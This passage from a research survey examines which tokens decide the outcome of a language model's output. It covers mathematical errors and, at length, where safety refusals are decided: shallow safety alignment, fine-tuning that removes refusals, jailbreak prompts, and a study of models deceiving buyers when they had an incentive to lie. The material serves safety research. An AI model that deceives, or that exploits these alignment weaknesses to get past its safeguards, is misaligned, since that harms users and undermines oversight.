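$\mathrm{SE}_t$ is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such estimates. The factor 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 95% level. A fall from 0.60 to 0.35 has a standard error of 0.085 and must exceed 0.24 to count as a cliff, which it narrowly does. A fall from 0.60 to 0.40 is too small to count. The smallest drop that can qualify is between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on where it starts and ends.

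The experiment covered seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model wrote one solution to each of 100 problems from GSM1K (school word problems), 100 from MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025. Ko and colleagues kept every solution, right or wrong, which avoids the distortion of collecting only failures. The rollouts took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors.

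Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs in the 1,610 solutions, concentrated in 358 solutions (22%). Most cliffs were moderate. Only 202 remained when they raised the fixed part of the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, which in practice requires a drop of about 0.3. Eighty were drops of more than about 0.5, or one for every 20 solutions.

The most important test was a second round of sampling. Ko and colleagues took wrong solutions with at least one cliff, cut them just before or just after the first cliff, and sampled 64 new continuations from each cut. The new continuations matter because the cliff was selected for looking bad in the old ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) was 0.60 just before the cliff and 0.23 just after it. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 0.37 is 0.23 to 0.50, which excludes zero even with only 21 solutions. On MATH500, the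 same model fell from 0.54 to 0.27 over 27 solutions. In both cases, one token removed at least half of the model's remaining chance of success, which is very direct evidence for the single-token view.

Cliffs were also common among this model's failures on GSM1K and MATH500. For GSM1K, Ko and colleagues give a second average over all wrong solutions, counting those without a cliff as zero. Together, the two averages imply that about 21 of the 29 wrong solutions had a cliff. The same calculation gives about half for MATH500. None of the model's wrong solutions on AIME had a cliff.

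Ko and colleagues also found that, with 64 attempts from just before the cliff, every model solved essentially every problem. They take this as evidence that the cliff had prevented success, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A cliff can only occur where the success probability is at least 0.18, and at that level 64 attempts will almost always include a success.

### Three types of cliff, one of which cannot be real

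Ko and colleagues sort cliffs by how the model came to write them. At a deterministic cliff, the model gave the token a probability above 99%. At an uncertain cliff, the token was still the model's first choice, but other tokens had a real chance. At a sampled-off cliff, the sampler happened to draw a token that was not the first choice. Sampled-off cliffs had an average probability of 20 to 29% in the three models for which the paper reports it.

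| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Average drop on new rollouts (solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 29% | 62% | 0.27 (53) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 25% | 55% | 0.30 (41) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 25% | 53% | 0.31 (48) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 42% | 28% | 0.19 (41) |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 36% | 19% | 0.11 (13) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45% | 30% | 21% | 0.12 (22) |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 34% | 18% | 0.13 (13) |

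The last column combines the wrong solutions from GSM1K and MATH500. Within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the deterministic share rises with model size and the sampled-off share falls. Ko and colleagues conclude that errors in larger models come less from unlucky sampling and more from tokens the model was bound to write.

That conclusion has a serious problem. A token's probability $p$ limits how far it can lower the success probability, just as it limits a rise. If $s$ is the success probability after the token and $a$ the average after the alternatives, then

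$$\text{drop} = ps + (1-p)a - s = (1-p)(a-s) \le 1-p$$

A token with a probability above 99% can therefore lower the success probability by at most 0.01, whereas a cliff requires a drop of at least 0.18. In this experiment the true drop is zero, because all seven models sampled only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 80 to 95%. A token above 99% is the only one left, so every rollout from just before it starts with it. The rollouts before and after the token therefore come from the same distribution, and any difference between them has to be due to chance or a fault in the set-up.

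About 207 of the 709 cliffs are deterministic, and the same kind of noise must have produced some of the others. The table is consistent with this. The average drop on new rollouts was about 0.3 in the models with few deterministic cliffs, but only 0.11 to 0.13 in the three models where nearly half the cliffs were deterministic, which is less than the minimum drop needed to qualify as a cliff.

False alarms may also explain the trend with model size. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the number of deterministic cliffs went from 37 to 32 to 46, while the number of other cliffs fell from 87 to 40 and then rose to 50. In the Llama family, deterministic cliffs increased from 10 to 28, probably because the smallest model's success probability was often too close to zero for noise to produce a drop. Ko and colleagues also found that Qwen3-0.6B had the same most likely token as Qwen3-8B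 at 44 of the larger model's 46 deterministic cliffs, and they suggest a bias shared across the family. But two related models would agree on almost any token to which one of them assigns 99% probability.

There is good evidence that the remaining cliffs, the uncertain and sampled-off ones, push answers into error. When Ko and colleagues replaced the token at each of Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs with the model's first choice, the probability of success rose in 15 cases. The Llama results, where more than half of the cliffs are sampled-off, are too large and consistent to be noise.

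### What training on cliffs achieved

If cliffs cause failures, training a model to avoid them should raise its accuracy. Ko and colleagues searched for cliffs in solutions to the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. At each cliff, they sampled 64 rollouts for each of the ten most likely tokens, then paired the cliff with alternatives that did not cause a drop. They trained separate copies of three models on each type of cliff, using preference training on that single token. The table gives the resulting percentage accuracy on GSM8K's test problems.

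| Model | Before training | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Uncertain, equal data | Sampled-off, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.5 | 64.0 |

The gains are large for so little data. The uncertain cliffs for Llama-3.1-8B came to about 21,000 tokens and raised accuracy by 2.4 points. Ordinary preference training used nearly 2 million tokens and raised it by 1.0. (The saving is in training only, since finding the cliffs takes an enormous number of rollouts.)

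However, the other two types had two to twelve times as much data as the deterministic type. When Ko and colleagues cut them to the same size (the "equal data" columns), their advantage over deterministic cliffs shrank to less than a point for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the deterministic cliffs did better for Llama-3.2-1B.

If deterministic cliffs are false alarms, that variant is roughly a control in which the chosen positions don't matter. It still added 2.2 points for each of the two small models, while changing the probability of deterministic cliffs by at most 0.06 percentage points. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than avoiding bad tokens. Any preference training on GSM8K solutions may help a weak model a little. A control with randomly chosen uncertain tokens would better separate that effect from the benefit of avoiding bad tokens.

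### Recovery after a cliff

Of the 358 solutions with a cliff, 116 (32.4%) still ended in the right answer, and 169 (47.2%) had more than one cliff. False alarms inflate both figures, but the first should be about that high even without them. Even in solutions that ended wrongly, new attempts started just after the first cliff succeeded 15% to 49% of the time on GSM1K and MATH500, depending on the model and benchmark. If the chance of success drops from 0.60 to 0.23, failure is likely, but 23% of continuations still reach the right answer.

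In one solution by Qwen3-4B to the first AIME 2025 problem, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token, partly recovered, then fell from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the mistake, which was a miscalculated value of 443. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. The success probability rose to 0.80, a larger change than either fall, and the final answer was correct. A search for drops alone would have flagged two tokens as triggers of failure in a successful solution and missed the correction.

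This is consistent with the single-token view if "decided" means that a few tokens account for much of the movement in either direction, but not if it means settled for good. Models that write long thinking traces have many more chances to correct an error, but Ko and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. They list longer reasoning, larger models and subjects other than mathematics as open questions.

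### Why an uncertain token is not the same as a pivotal one

A separate line of research identifies important tokens by entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Half the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a 60–40 split between two tokens. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Word endings and fragments of code had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". Bigelow and colleagues used that name for tokens that resampling showed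 to change the distribution of outcomes, but Wang and colleagues did no resampling.

Wang and colleagues tested the importance of high-entropy tokens through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the tokens of successful attempts become more probable. They trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. With Qwen3-8B this worked about as well as training on every token. With Qwen3-32B it worked better, by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025, or two to three more problems out of 30. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse.

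When a token already has a probability of 99.9%, making it more probable changes almost nothing, so such tokens contribute very little to training whatever their role in the solution. This explains at least part of the result, which therefore doesn't prove that a fifth of the tokens decide the answer. A similar explanation applies to another experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy far more than lowering it elsewhere, since a lower temperature has almost no effect where one token is nearly certain.

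A large swing occurs only when the model has a real chance of choosing different tokens and those tokens lead to different outcomes. Entropy measures only the first condition. If "company" and "company's" are equally likely and both lead to the right answer 60% of the time, entropy is 0.69 but the swing is zero. If one token has a 90% probability and leads to the right answer 80% of the time, while the other leads to it only 10% of the time, entropy is just 0.33, but drawing the second token lowers the chance of a right answer from 73% to 10%.

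The "company" example comes from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), which uses rollouts to detect forking tokens because high entropy often marks only a choice between synonyms. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reaches a similar position with an information-theoretic bound that rules out large expected shifts at low-entropy positions. High-entropy tokens are therefore only candidates for importance, which also follows from the drop formula above.

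Other replies dispute which tokens matter for training.

- *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the top 1% by entropy with the 1% of tokens that had the lowest probability. The high-entropy group consisted largely of terms like "sqrt" and "times" and line breaks, while "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were common in the low-probability group.
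- *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) keeps all the tokens in training and applies different constraints to the two groups, because leaving out the low-entropy ones risks damaging what the model already knows.
- *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues for combining entropy with the probability of the token that the model actually drew.
- *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that average token entropy does not reliably track reasoning performance. It mixes uncertainty about whether the solution will succeed with uncertainty about which of several methods to use.

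A model that gives similar probabilities to two valid methods has high entropy but may be equally likely to succeed with either, so high entropy does not necessarily mean a swing.

### Ordinary words that change the answer

The most memorable examples in this literature are words that seem to carry no information about the answer. In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, Modenbach (2026) had two models reason about chess positions and recommend a move. For each token of the greedy reply, he swapped in the model's second choice and let it continue. In one game the reply began "Let's analyze the". The model recommended a pawn move if the next word was "position" and a knight move if it was "step". Modenbach collected about 4,000 swaps that changed the recommendation. They typically changed the evaluation by Stockfish, a chess engine, by about 0.9 pawns.

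*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three school problems on which Llama-3.2-3B goes wrong after a comma, a full stop or the word "The". In one of them, the model writes "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, and goes on to leave the host of the birthday party out of its count. Weakening an internal signal that favours common tokens makes the model write "invited" instead of the comma, and it then counts the host. "Invited" was already among the model's top three choices.

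These cases show that a trivial-looking token can come before a different answer, but they're weaker evidence of pivotal tokens than Ko and colleagues' rollouts, because both studies used a single greedy continuation per token. If a model is split 51–49 between two chess moves, a small disturbance could switch the greedy reply from one to the other while hardly changing the probability of either. Chess positions often have several reasonable moves, so this is probably common. *The Direction of Ignorance* presents its examples as illustrations, not as a causal analysis.

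Which tokens turn up also depends on the method. On AIME problems, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) chooses branching points by the model's confidence, and its most frequent forking tokens are digits, variables and signs such as "=" and "−". In Lin and colleagues' GSM8K solutions, numbers were the most common type of critical token, although function words and punctuation also appeared often. A word as innocuous as "the" does sometimes ruin a proof, but there's no good evidence that this is typical.

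### How far this carries over to harmful text

Rios-Sialer sketches how resampling could find the turning point in a toxic joke, using a toxicity classifier to score the samples. The average score should begin near 0, since the model's outputs are usually not toxic, and end near 1. The toxic fork is the token where the average jumps, for example from 0.1 to 0.7. Rios-Sialer made up these numbers to explain the idea and reports no experiment alongside them.

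As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have resampled harmful replies at every token and reported how much the outcomes change, though several recent projects do part of this.

*FORGE* (2026) takes toxic replies produced by greedy decoding, removes one token at a time to see how the toxicity score changes, and selects a position to repair. It then tries the model's other leading candidates at that position, continues from each, and sorts them by whether the reply stays toxic. This method resembles Ruan and colleagues' substitution test for mathematics and has the same weakness of relying on one continuation per candidate.

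In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of harm from 16 continuations of each prefix, with prefixes between 5 and 20 tokens long. They use the estimates to train a safety monitor and don't look for jumps in the probability. Sixteen continuations would be too few to find them, because if the true probability is one half, two such estimates typically differ by about 0.18 through chance alone.

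*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling eight continuations from each of several partial replies that were still safe, then selecting 16 partial replies for which three to five of the eight continuations turned unsafe. Some harmless-looking prefixes can therefore lead to either a safe or an unsafe reply, and a pivotal token could not occur in the middle of a reply without such prefixes.

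The largest related resampling study, Merrill and Srivastava's *The Point of No Return* (2026), examined deception. It placed four reasoning models in situations where they had an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so, such as selling a used car with hidden defects, and sampled 50 continuations after selected sentences of each thinking trace. Between 16 and 58% of the deceptive traces, depending on the model, had a sentence that raised the chance of deception by more than 0.3. In three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no such sentence. The results make abrupt shifts towards bad behaviour plausible outside mathematics, but sentences averaged 9 to 15 words, and the rise could come from one word or from several together.

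Harmful text is also likely to have fewer pivotal tokens than mathematical solutions. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a single wrong digit is enough to miss it. But many differently worded replies can be equally harmful, so most word choices should not change the probability of harm. The most likely exceptions are tokens that switch a reply between helping and refusing. Pivotal tokens also depend on the initial probability. Llama-3.2-1B produced 30 wrong AIME solutions with no cliffs, because its success probability never reached 5%. Similarly, if a model almost always refuses a request, its probability of harm stays near zero except on the rare runs when it complies.

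The compute required doesn't fully explain the gap. By Ko and colleagues' formula, sampling 64 rollouts at each position of a 300-token reply takes about $64 \times 300^2/2$, or 2.9 million tokens. Their 700 solutions to GSM1K problems took 392 hours of processor time, so an academic group could manage a few hundred replies from a small model. Labelling is harder. A judge would have to read 19,200 continuations for each reply and would sometimes mislabel them, whereas a program can check maths answers almost without error by comparing two numbers.

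## The case that safety is decided in the opening tokens

Chat models tend to refuse harmful requests in the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two chat models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model from Google opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues argue that the safety of such models rests largely on these opening words, because safety training changes little else. They call this shallow safety alignment.

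### What safety training changes

Some of their evidence comes from base models, which are trained to continue text but have had no chat or safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. These models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could work just by teaching them to start one.

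To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every position $t$ of a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_t = \sum_w p_{\text{chat}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(w)}{p_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

Here $w$ runs over the possible next tokens, and both models receive the same request and the same answer so far. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.99 and "Sure" 0.01, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.5. If the two models give every token the same probability, it is 0. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

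Part of that early difference may be unrelated to safety, since chat training also teaches a model how to begin an answer. The divergence measures how far training moved the probabilities at a position, and a large change doesn't necessarily mean that which token the model samples there affects the outcome.

The chat models had little protection once a reply had started badly. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With the first 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the effect.

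To address this, Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful request, and half the time they put 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The trained model continued harmfully in only 2.8% of cases after five harmful tokens and 4.5% after 40. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as expected if the training affected more than the opening tokens. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

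In another experiment, Qi and colleagues protected the opening tokens instead. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose only to 4.6% when they kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values during the same training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* applies the same idea to particular words, called "safety tokens", instead of positions.

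### Why later tokens learn so little

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful opening that the training could penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds a mathematical explanation. When training makes a target token more probable, the push on that token's raw score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.98 after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is only 0.02. The paper proves that if the base model is nearly certain of every token beyond some point in a refusal, training barely changes those tokens' probabilities. The proof covers both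 plain imitation of refusals and direct preference optimization, for a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps.

Real refusals are less predictable than the proof assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at roughly 0.5. At that level, 300 later tokens would produce a total push of about 150, compared with at most 5 from the first five. Predictability alone therefore can't explain why training concentrates on the opening.

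A weaker form of the explanation still works, because pushes in opposite directions cancel. If the base model and the training refusals both continue "I cannot" with "help" half the time and "assist" half the time, the pushes average out to zero even though neither word is predictable. The explanation therefore requires only that the base model already continue refusals the way the training data do, and the experiment with refusal phrases suggests that it largely does.

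An earlier account, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), gives position a larger role. It argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while longer context dilutes the signal from later tokens. But position can't be the whole explanation, since 256 recovery examples were enough to change the model's behaviour well into a reply. A refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very improbable before training, so it produces a strong training signal wherever it occurs.

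A model's tendency to stay consistent with the text so far can sustain harmful replies as well as safe ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that a reply that opens with a refusal can still become unsafe if harmful text is introduced later. Training models to recover from bad starts only partly protected against this.

### Forcing a single word

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, narrowed the opening to its first token. They collected refusals from eight models and recorded how each began. Refusals from two 2023 models started with "I" about 87% of the time, and those from the other six, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, always did.

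Gu and colleagues then made four of the smaller models start every reply with a token from the openings of their typical refusals, usually "I". They tested the models on eight kinds of prompt designed to get around safety training, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The average rating across the eight kinds fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for Vicuna-7B and from 2.9 to 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

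But "I" can also begin a helpful reply, such as "I'd be happy to help". On harmless questions that sound dangerous, forcing the token raised the refusal rate by only one or two percentage points in three of the models, and from 12.0% to 20.8% in Gemma-2-9B. The word's effect therefore depends heavily on the prompt. Even if every refusal starts with "I", many helpful replies may too, so the counts don't show how much a model's own choice of first word determines whether it refuses.

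### The first token of a thinking trace

In a reasoning model, the opening tokens are part of the thinking trace. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training Qwen and Llama models on text from its much larger model R1.

Yang and colleagues tracked a refusal signal in the models' hidden states. In each layer, they measured how strongly a token's hidden state matched a pattern associated with refusal (the dot product of the two), then averaged the results over all layers. Each layer's pattern came from an ordinary chat model of the same family. Strengthening the pattern in the 8-billion-parameter model lowered its rate of harmful replies on one benchmark from 45% to 21%, and weakening it raised the rate to 75%.

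While the models processed a harmful prompt, the signal in the distilled models stayed fairly close to that in the chat models. At the first generated token, it fell sharply in the distilled models but stayed high in the chat models. Yang and colleagues call this onset refusal collapse. The gap between each pair of models, relative to the size of the signal, widened at that token by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

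Yang and colleagues then made two of the models begin their thinking with the word "Safety". On StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, the rate of harmful replies fell from 49.20% to 20.13% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.38% to 4.47% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The table also shows the effect of an eight-token phrase about safety, including how often it made the models refuse harmless questions. Qwen3-8B is a newer model they added for comparison.

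| Model | Harmful replies, normal start | Harmful replies, "Safety" | Harmful replies, eight-token phrase | Harmless questions refused, normal start | Harmless questions refused, eight-token phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 49.2% | 20.1% | 24.6% | 13.2% | 38.0% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 37.4% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | not tested | 0.3% | 1.6% | 6.0% |

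Longer phrases usually worked no better than the single word, so the effect doesn't depend on protecting more tokens. Strengthening the refusal pattern at the first token alone worked about as well, lowering the rates to 15.0% and 7.4%. Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token to make the models safer, and its effect depended on where it was placed. A token just before the thinking cut the 8-billion-parameter model's rate to 2.2%, but one trained the same way and placed before the user's prompt left the rate at 41.9%.

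It is less clear that the collapse explains the harmful replies. The signal also dropped on harmless prompts in the 8-billion-parameter model, though not in the 7-billion one. The 7-billion model gave more harmful replies than the 8-billion model despite a much smaller collapse. The forced phrases were all about safety, so without a neutral word for comparison, it's unclear whether the benefit came from the meaning of "Safety" or just from replacing the usual opening. All the models were small, and Qwen3-8B's low starting rate suggests the problem is much milder in some newer ones.

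### A drop at the start or at the end of thinking

A year earlier, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) had found a drop in predicted refusal at the opposite end of the thinking trace, reported in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's hidden state at every token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including the same distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the prompt and thinking, stayed high, and then fell steeply at the last few tokens before the reply. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

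Yin and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the model intended to refuse until the last moment. But the classifier may have learned to recognise a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse, because all its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of other replies came from ordinary conversations. In that case, a model that was reasoning towards a harmful answer would also score high throughout.

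The two studies also differ in ways that could hide either drop. Yang and colleagues averaged a signal over all layers, while Yin and colleagues used only the last layer, where their drop was larger. Yin and colleagues also rescaled every sequence to a common length before averaging, which could blur a one-token dip at the start of thinking. Both drops may well be real, and interventions at both places changed behaviour. Yin and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens, lowered the refusal score at the end of thinking. Disabling those heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%.

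However, Yin and colleagues found the drop at a nearly fixed sequence of tokens that ends the model's thinking. If the model always writes the same tokens there, the probability of harm can't change, just as the probability of success can't change at a deterministic cliff. The drop could still reflect a change in how the network processes the trace as it switches from thinking to replying, but it doesn't mark a pivotal token.

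Resampling gives a more direct answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five thinking traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five replies after each trace. They scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. In the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.212 across all 25 replies to a prompt, but 0.108 across the five replies that shared a trace. The 7-billion-parameter model had similar figures. Much of the variation therefore arises during thinking, but a good deal still arises in the reply. Some of the variation within a trace may reflect how detailed the harmful replies are, since the score measures that too.

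### Whether the opening varies in ordinary sampling

As in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, a forced opening can change the outcome even if the model's own choice of opening rarely does. (Text that a model would never have written may also affect it differently from its own words.)

In the distilled models, the first token can't explain much about which replies turn out harmful. Yang and colleagues sampled many replies and found that the vast majority began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. Forcing the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with "Safety" lowers the rate of harmful replies by 33 percentage points. But if the model would write that word only once in 1,000 runs, drawing the usual opening on the other 999 raises the probability of harm by only about 0.03 percentage points from its level before the word was drawn. The choice between "Okay" and "Alright"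 could matter more, since both have a substantial probability, but Yang and colleagues don't compare their outcomes.

Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts where the outcome depended strongly on which trace the model wrote, then sampled ten continuations after each sentence. In the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, the outcome was often settled by the end of the first sentence. Selecting prompts this way ensured that the trace mattered, but not that it would matter so early.

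For one request about identity theft, the model complied almost every time after a sentence starting "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might", but refused all 15 times after one starting "Okay, so someone is asking me". The same sentences had similar effects in the 7-billion-parameter model, perhaps because both models had learned from R1.

Yamaguchi and colleagues list 28 such openings for six prompts, all beginning with "Okay" or "Alright". In nine of them, the model writes that someone or "the user" is asking for something, and the average compliance score after each of these was at most 0.07. The other 19, most of which describe the task as the model's own, had scores from 0 to 0.99, with an average of 0.60. Compliance seems to depend on whether the model starts by describing a request or by taking on the task, which is often clear within the first few words.

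This is the best evidence for the opening-token view, because the model wrote these sentences itself in ordinary sampling. But it comes from a selected group of prompts and mainly from one small model. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome on prompts selected in the same way settled gradually over the trace. Unlike the distilled models, GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to consider safety rules while thinking. That may explain the difference, but so may its larger size.

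For chat models without a thinking trace, the evidence is weaker than the experiments suggest. The Gemma chat model that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful replies only 2.1% of the time. The identity for squared swings therefore limits their total across all the tokens of a reply to an average of at most 0.021 per prompt, so the opening tokens can decide very little. A proper test would use prompts that a chat model sometimes refuses and measure what share of the total falls on the first five tokens. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report that share.

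### Moving the decision by training

If shallow alignment results from training, different training should be able to move the decision away from the opening tokens. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) told two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then a reply. It trained them with reinforcement learning on conversations in which a harmful request emerges over several turns. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the model wrote a reply and its decision matched the known nature of the conversation.

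With that version, the share of safe replies on such conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. With the instructions alone, the shares were 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. The trained models also refused more harmless questions. On one test, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained models and the same models with only the instructions. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked near the usual position of the decision, and then faded, whereas Qi and colleagues found an early peak. However, Ma and colleagues measured it on the original models' replies, which contain no assessment or decision. The curve therefore shows that training affected later positions, but not that the change was concentrated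 on the decision.

Their other experiments are more convincing. When Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision with REFUSE, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. When they overwrote it with COMPLY, the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained ones remained much safer, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision. Removing the decision from the format did more damage than removing the assessment. So the decisive position can move, although the instructions created the new position and training strengthened it.

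Ma and colleagues also sampled the models' decisions in the ordinary way, twelve times for each of 104 harmful requests. The untrained Llama model occasionally produced COMPLY instead of REFUSE. About two-thirds of its replies after COMPLY were harmful, compared with almost none after REFUSE, so the decision was a pivotal token for that model. The trained models almost never produced COMPLY, so sampling rarely changed their decision.

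## The case that the decision comes before the visible text

On the before-the-text view, sampling rarely changes whether most models refuse, as was true of the models that Ma and colleagues trained. Apart from rounding differences, nothing random happens until the sampler draws the first token, so the model's internal state up to then depends only on the prompt. If the view is right, the prompt alone usually puts $H_0$ close to 0 or 1, and the tokens mostly reveal a disposition the model already has.

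Prompts make a big difference to whether a model complies with a harmful request. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 12% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, and with 91% of those in FORTRESS, whose prompts experts wrote to get around safety training. We still need evidence on how much the outcome can vary once the prompt is fixed.

### Reading refusal from the first token

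Ri and colleagues studied four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model replied once to 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. Four safety classifiers labelled the final responses, and a response counted as a refusal if at least three of them agreed. Ri and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the thinking trace. They tested the probe only on prompts left out of its training.

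Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random refusal above a random compliance, was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Guessing gives 0.5. When a cut-off was used to turn its scores into yes-or-no predictions, its accuracy was 76 to 88%, with refusals and compliances weighted equally.

A second probe, trained only on the text of the first token, did little better than guessing. Across all prompts, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 for three of the models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the later layers of distilled reasoning models favour "Okay" and "Alright" whether or not the model goes on to refuse. The useful information is in the hidden state, which reflects the whole prompt.

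Probes for that information at 20 positions in the prompt predicted poorly over most of its length, then improved sharply near the end, before the model had written anything. We would expect this if the model forms a disposition once it has the whole request. But the last layer mainly predicts the user's next word until the prompt ends, so other layers could carry the signal earlier.

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the hidden states of refusals and compliances were at each point in the thinking trace, relative to the spread within each group. The separation was large at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern. Hidden states in the middle of a trace also reflect whatever the trace is discussing, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model becomes undecided.

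### How much the thinking changes

A disposition that is readable at the start could still change during thinking. To test this, Ri and colleagues sampled eight thinking traces per prompt and cut each one after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length. They sampled eight final responses from every cut and computed

$$\text{continuation variance} = \mathbb{E}[4q(1-q)]$$

where $q$ is the fraction of the eight responses that refuse, and the average runs over the traces. If six of the eight refuse, the value is $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. If all eight agree, it is 0. A fair coin would average 0.875, a little below the maximum of 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

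In all four models, the value was below 0.2 after 20% of the thinking and kept falling as the prefix grew. Ri and colleagues conclude that the later thinking mostly follows the course set by the early prefix.

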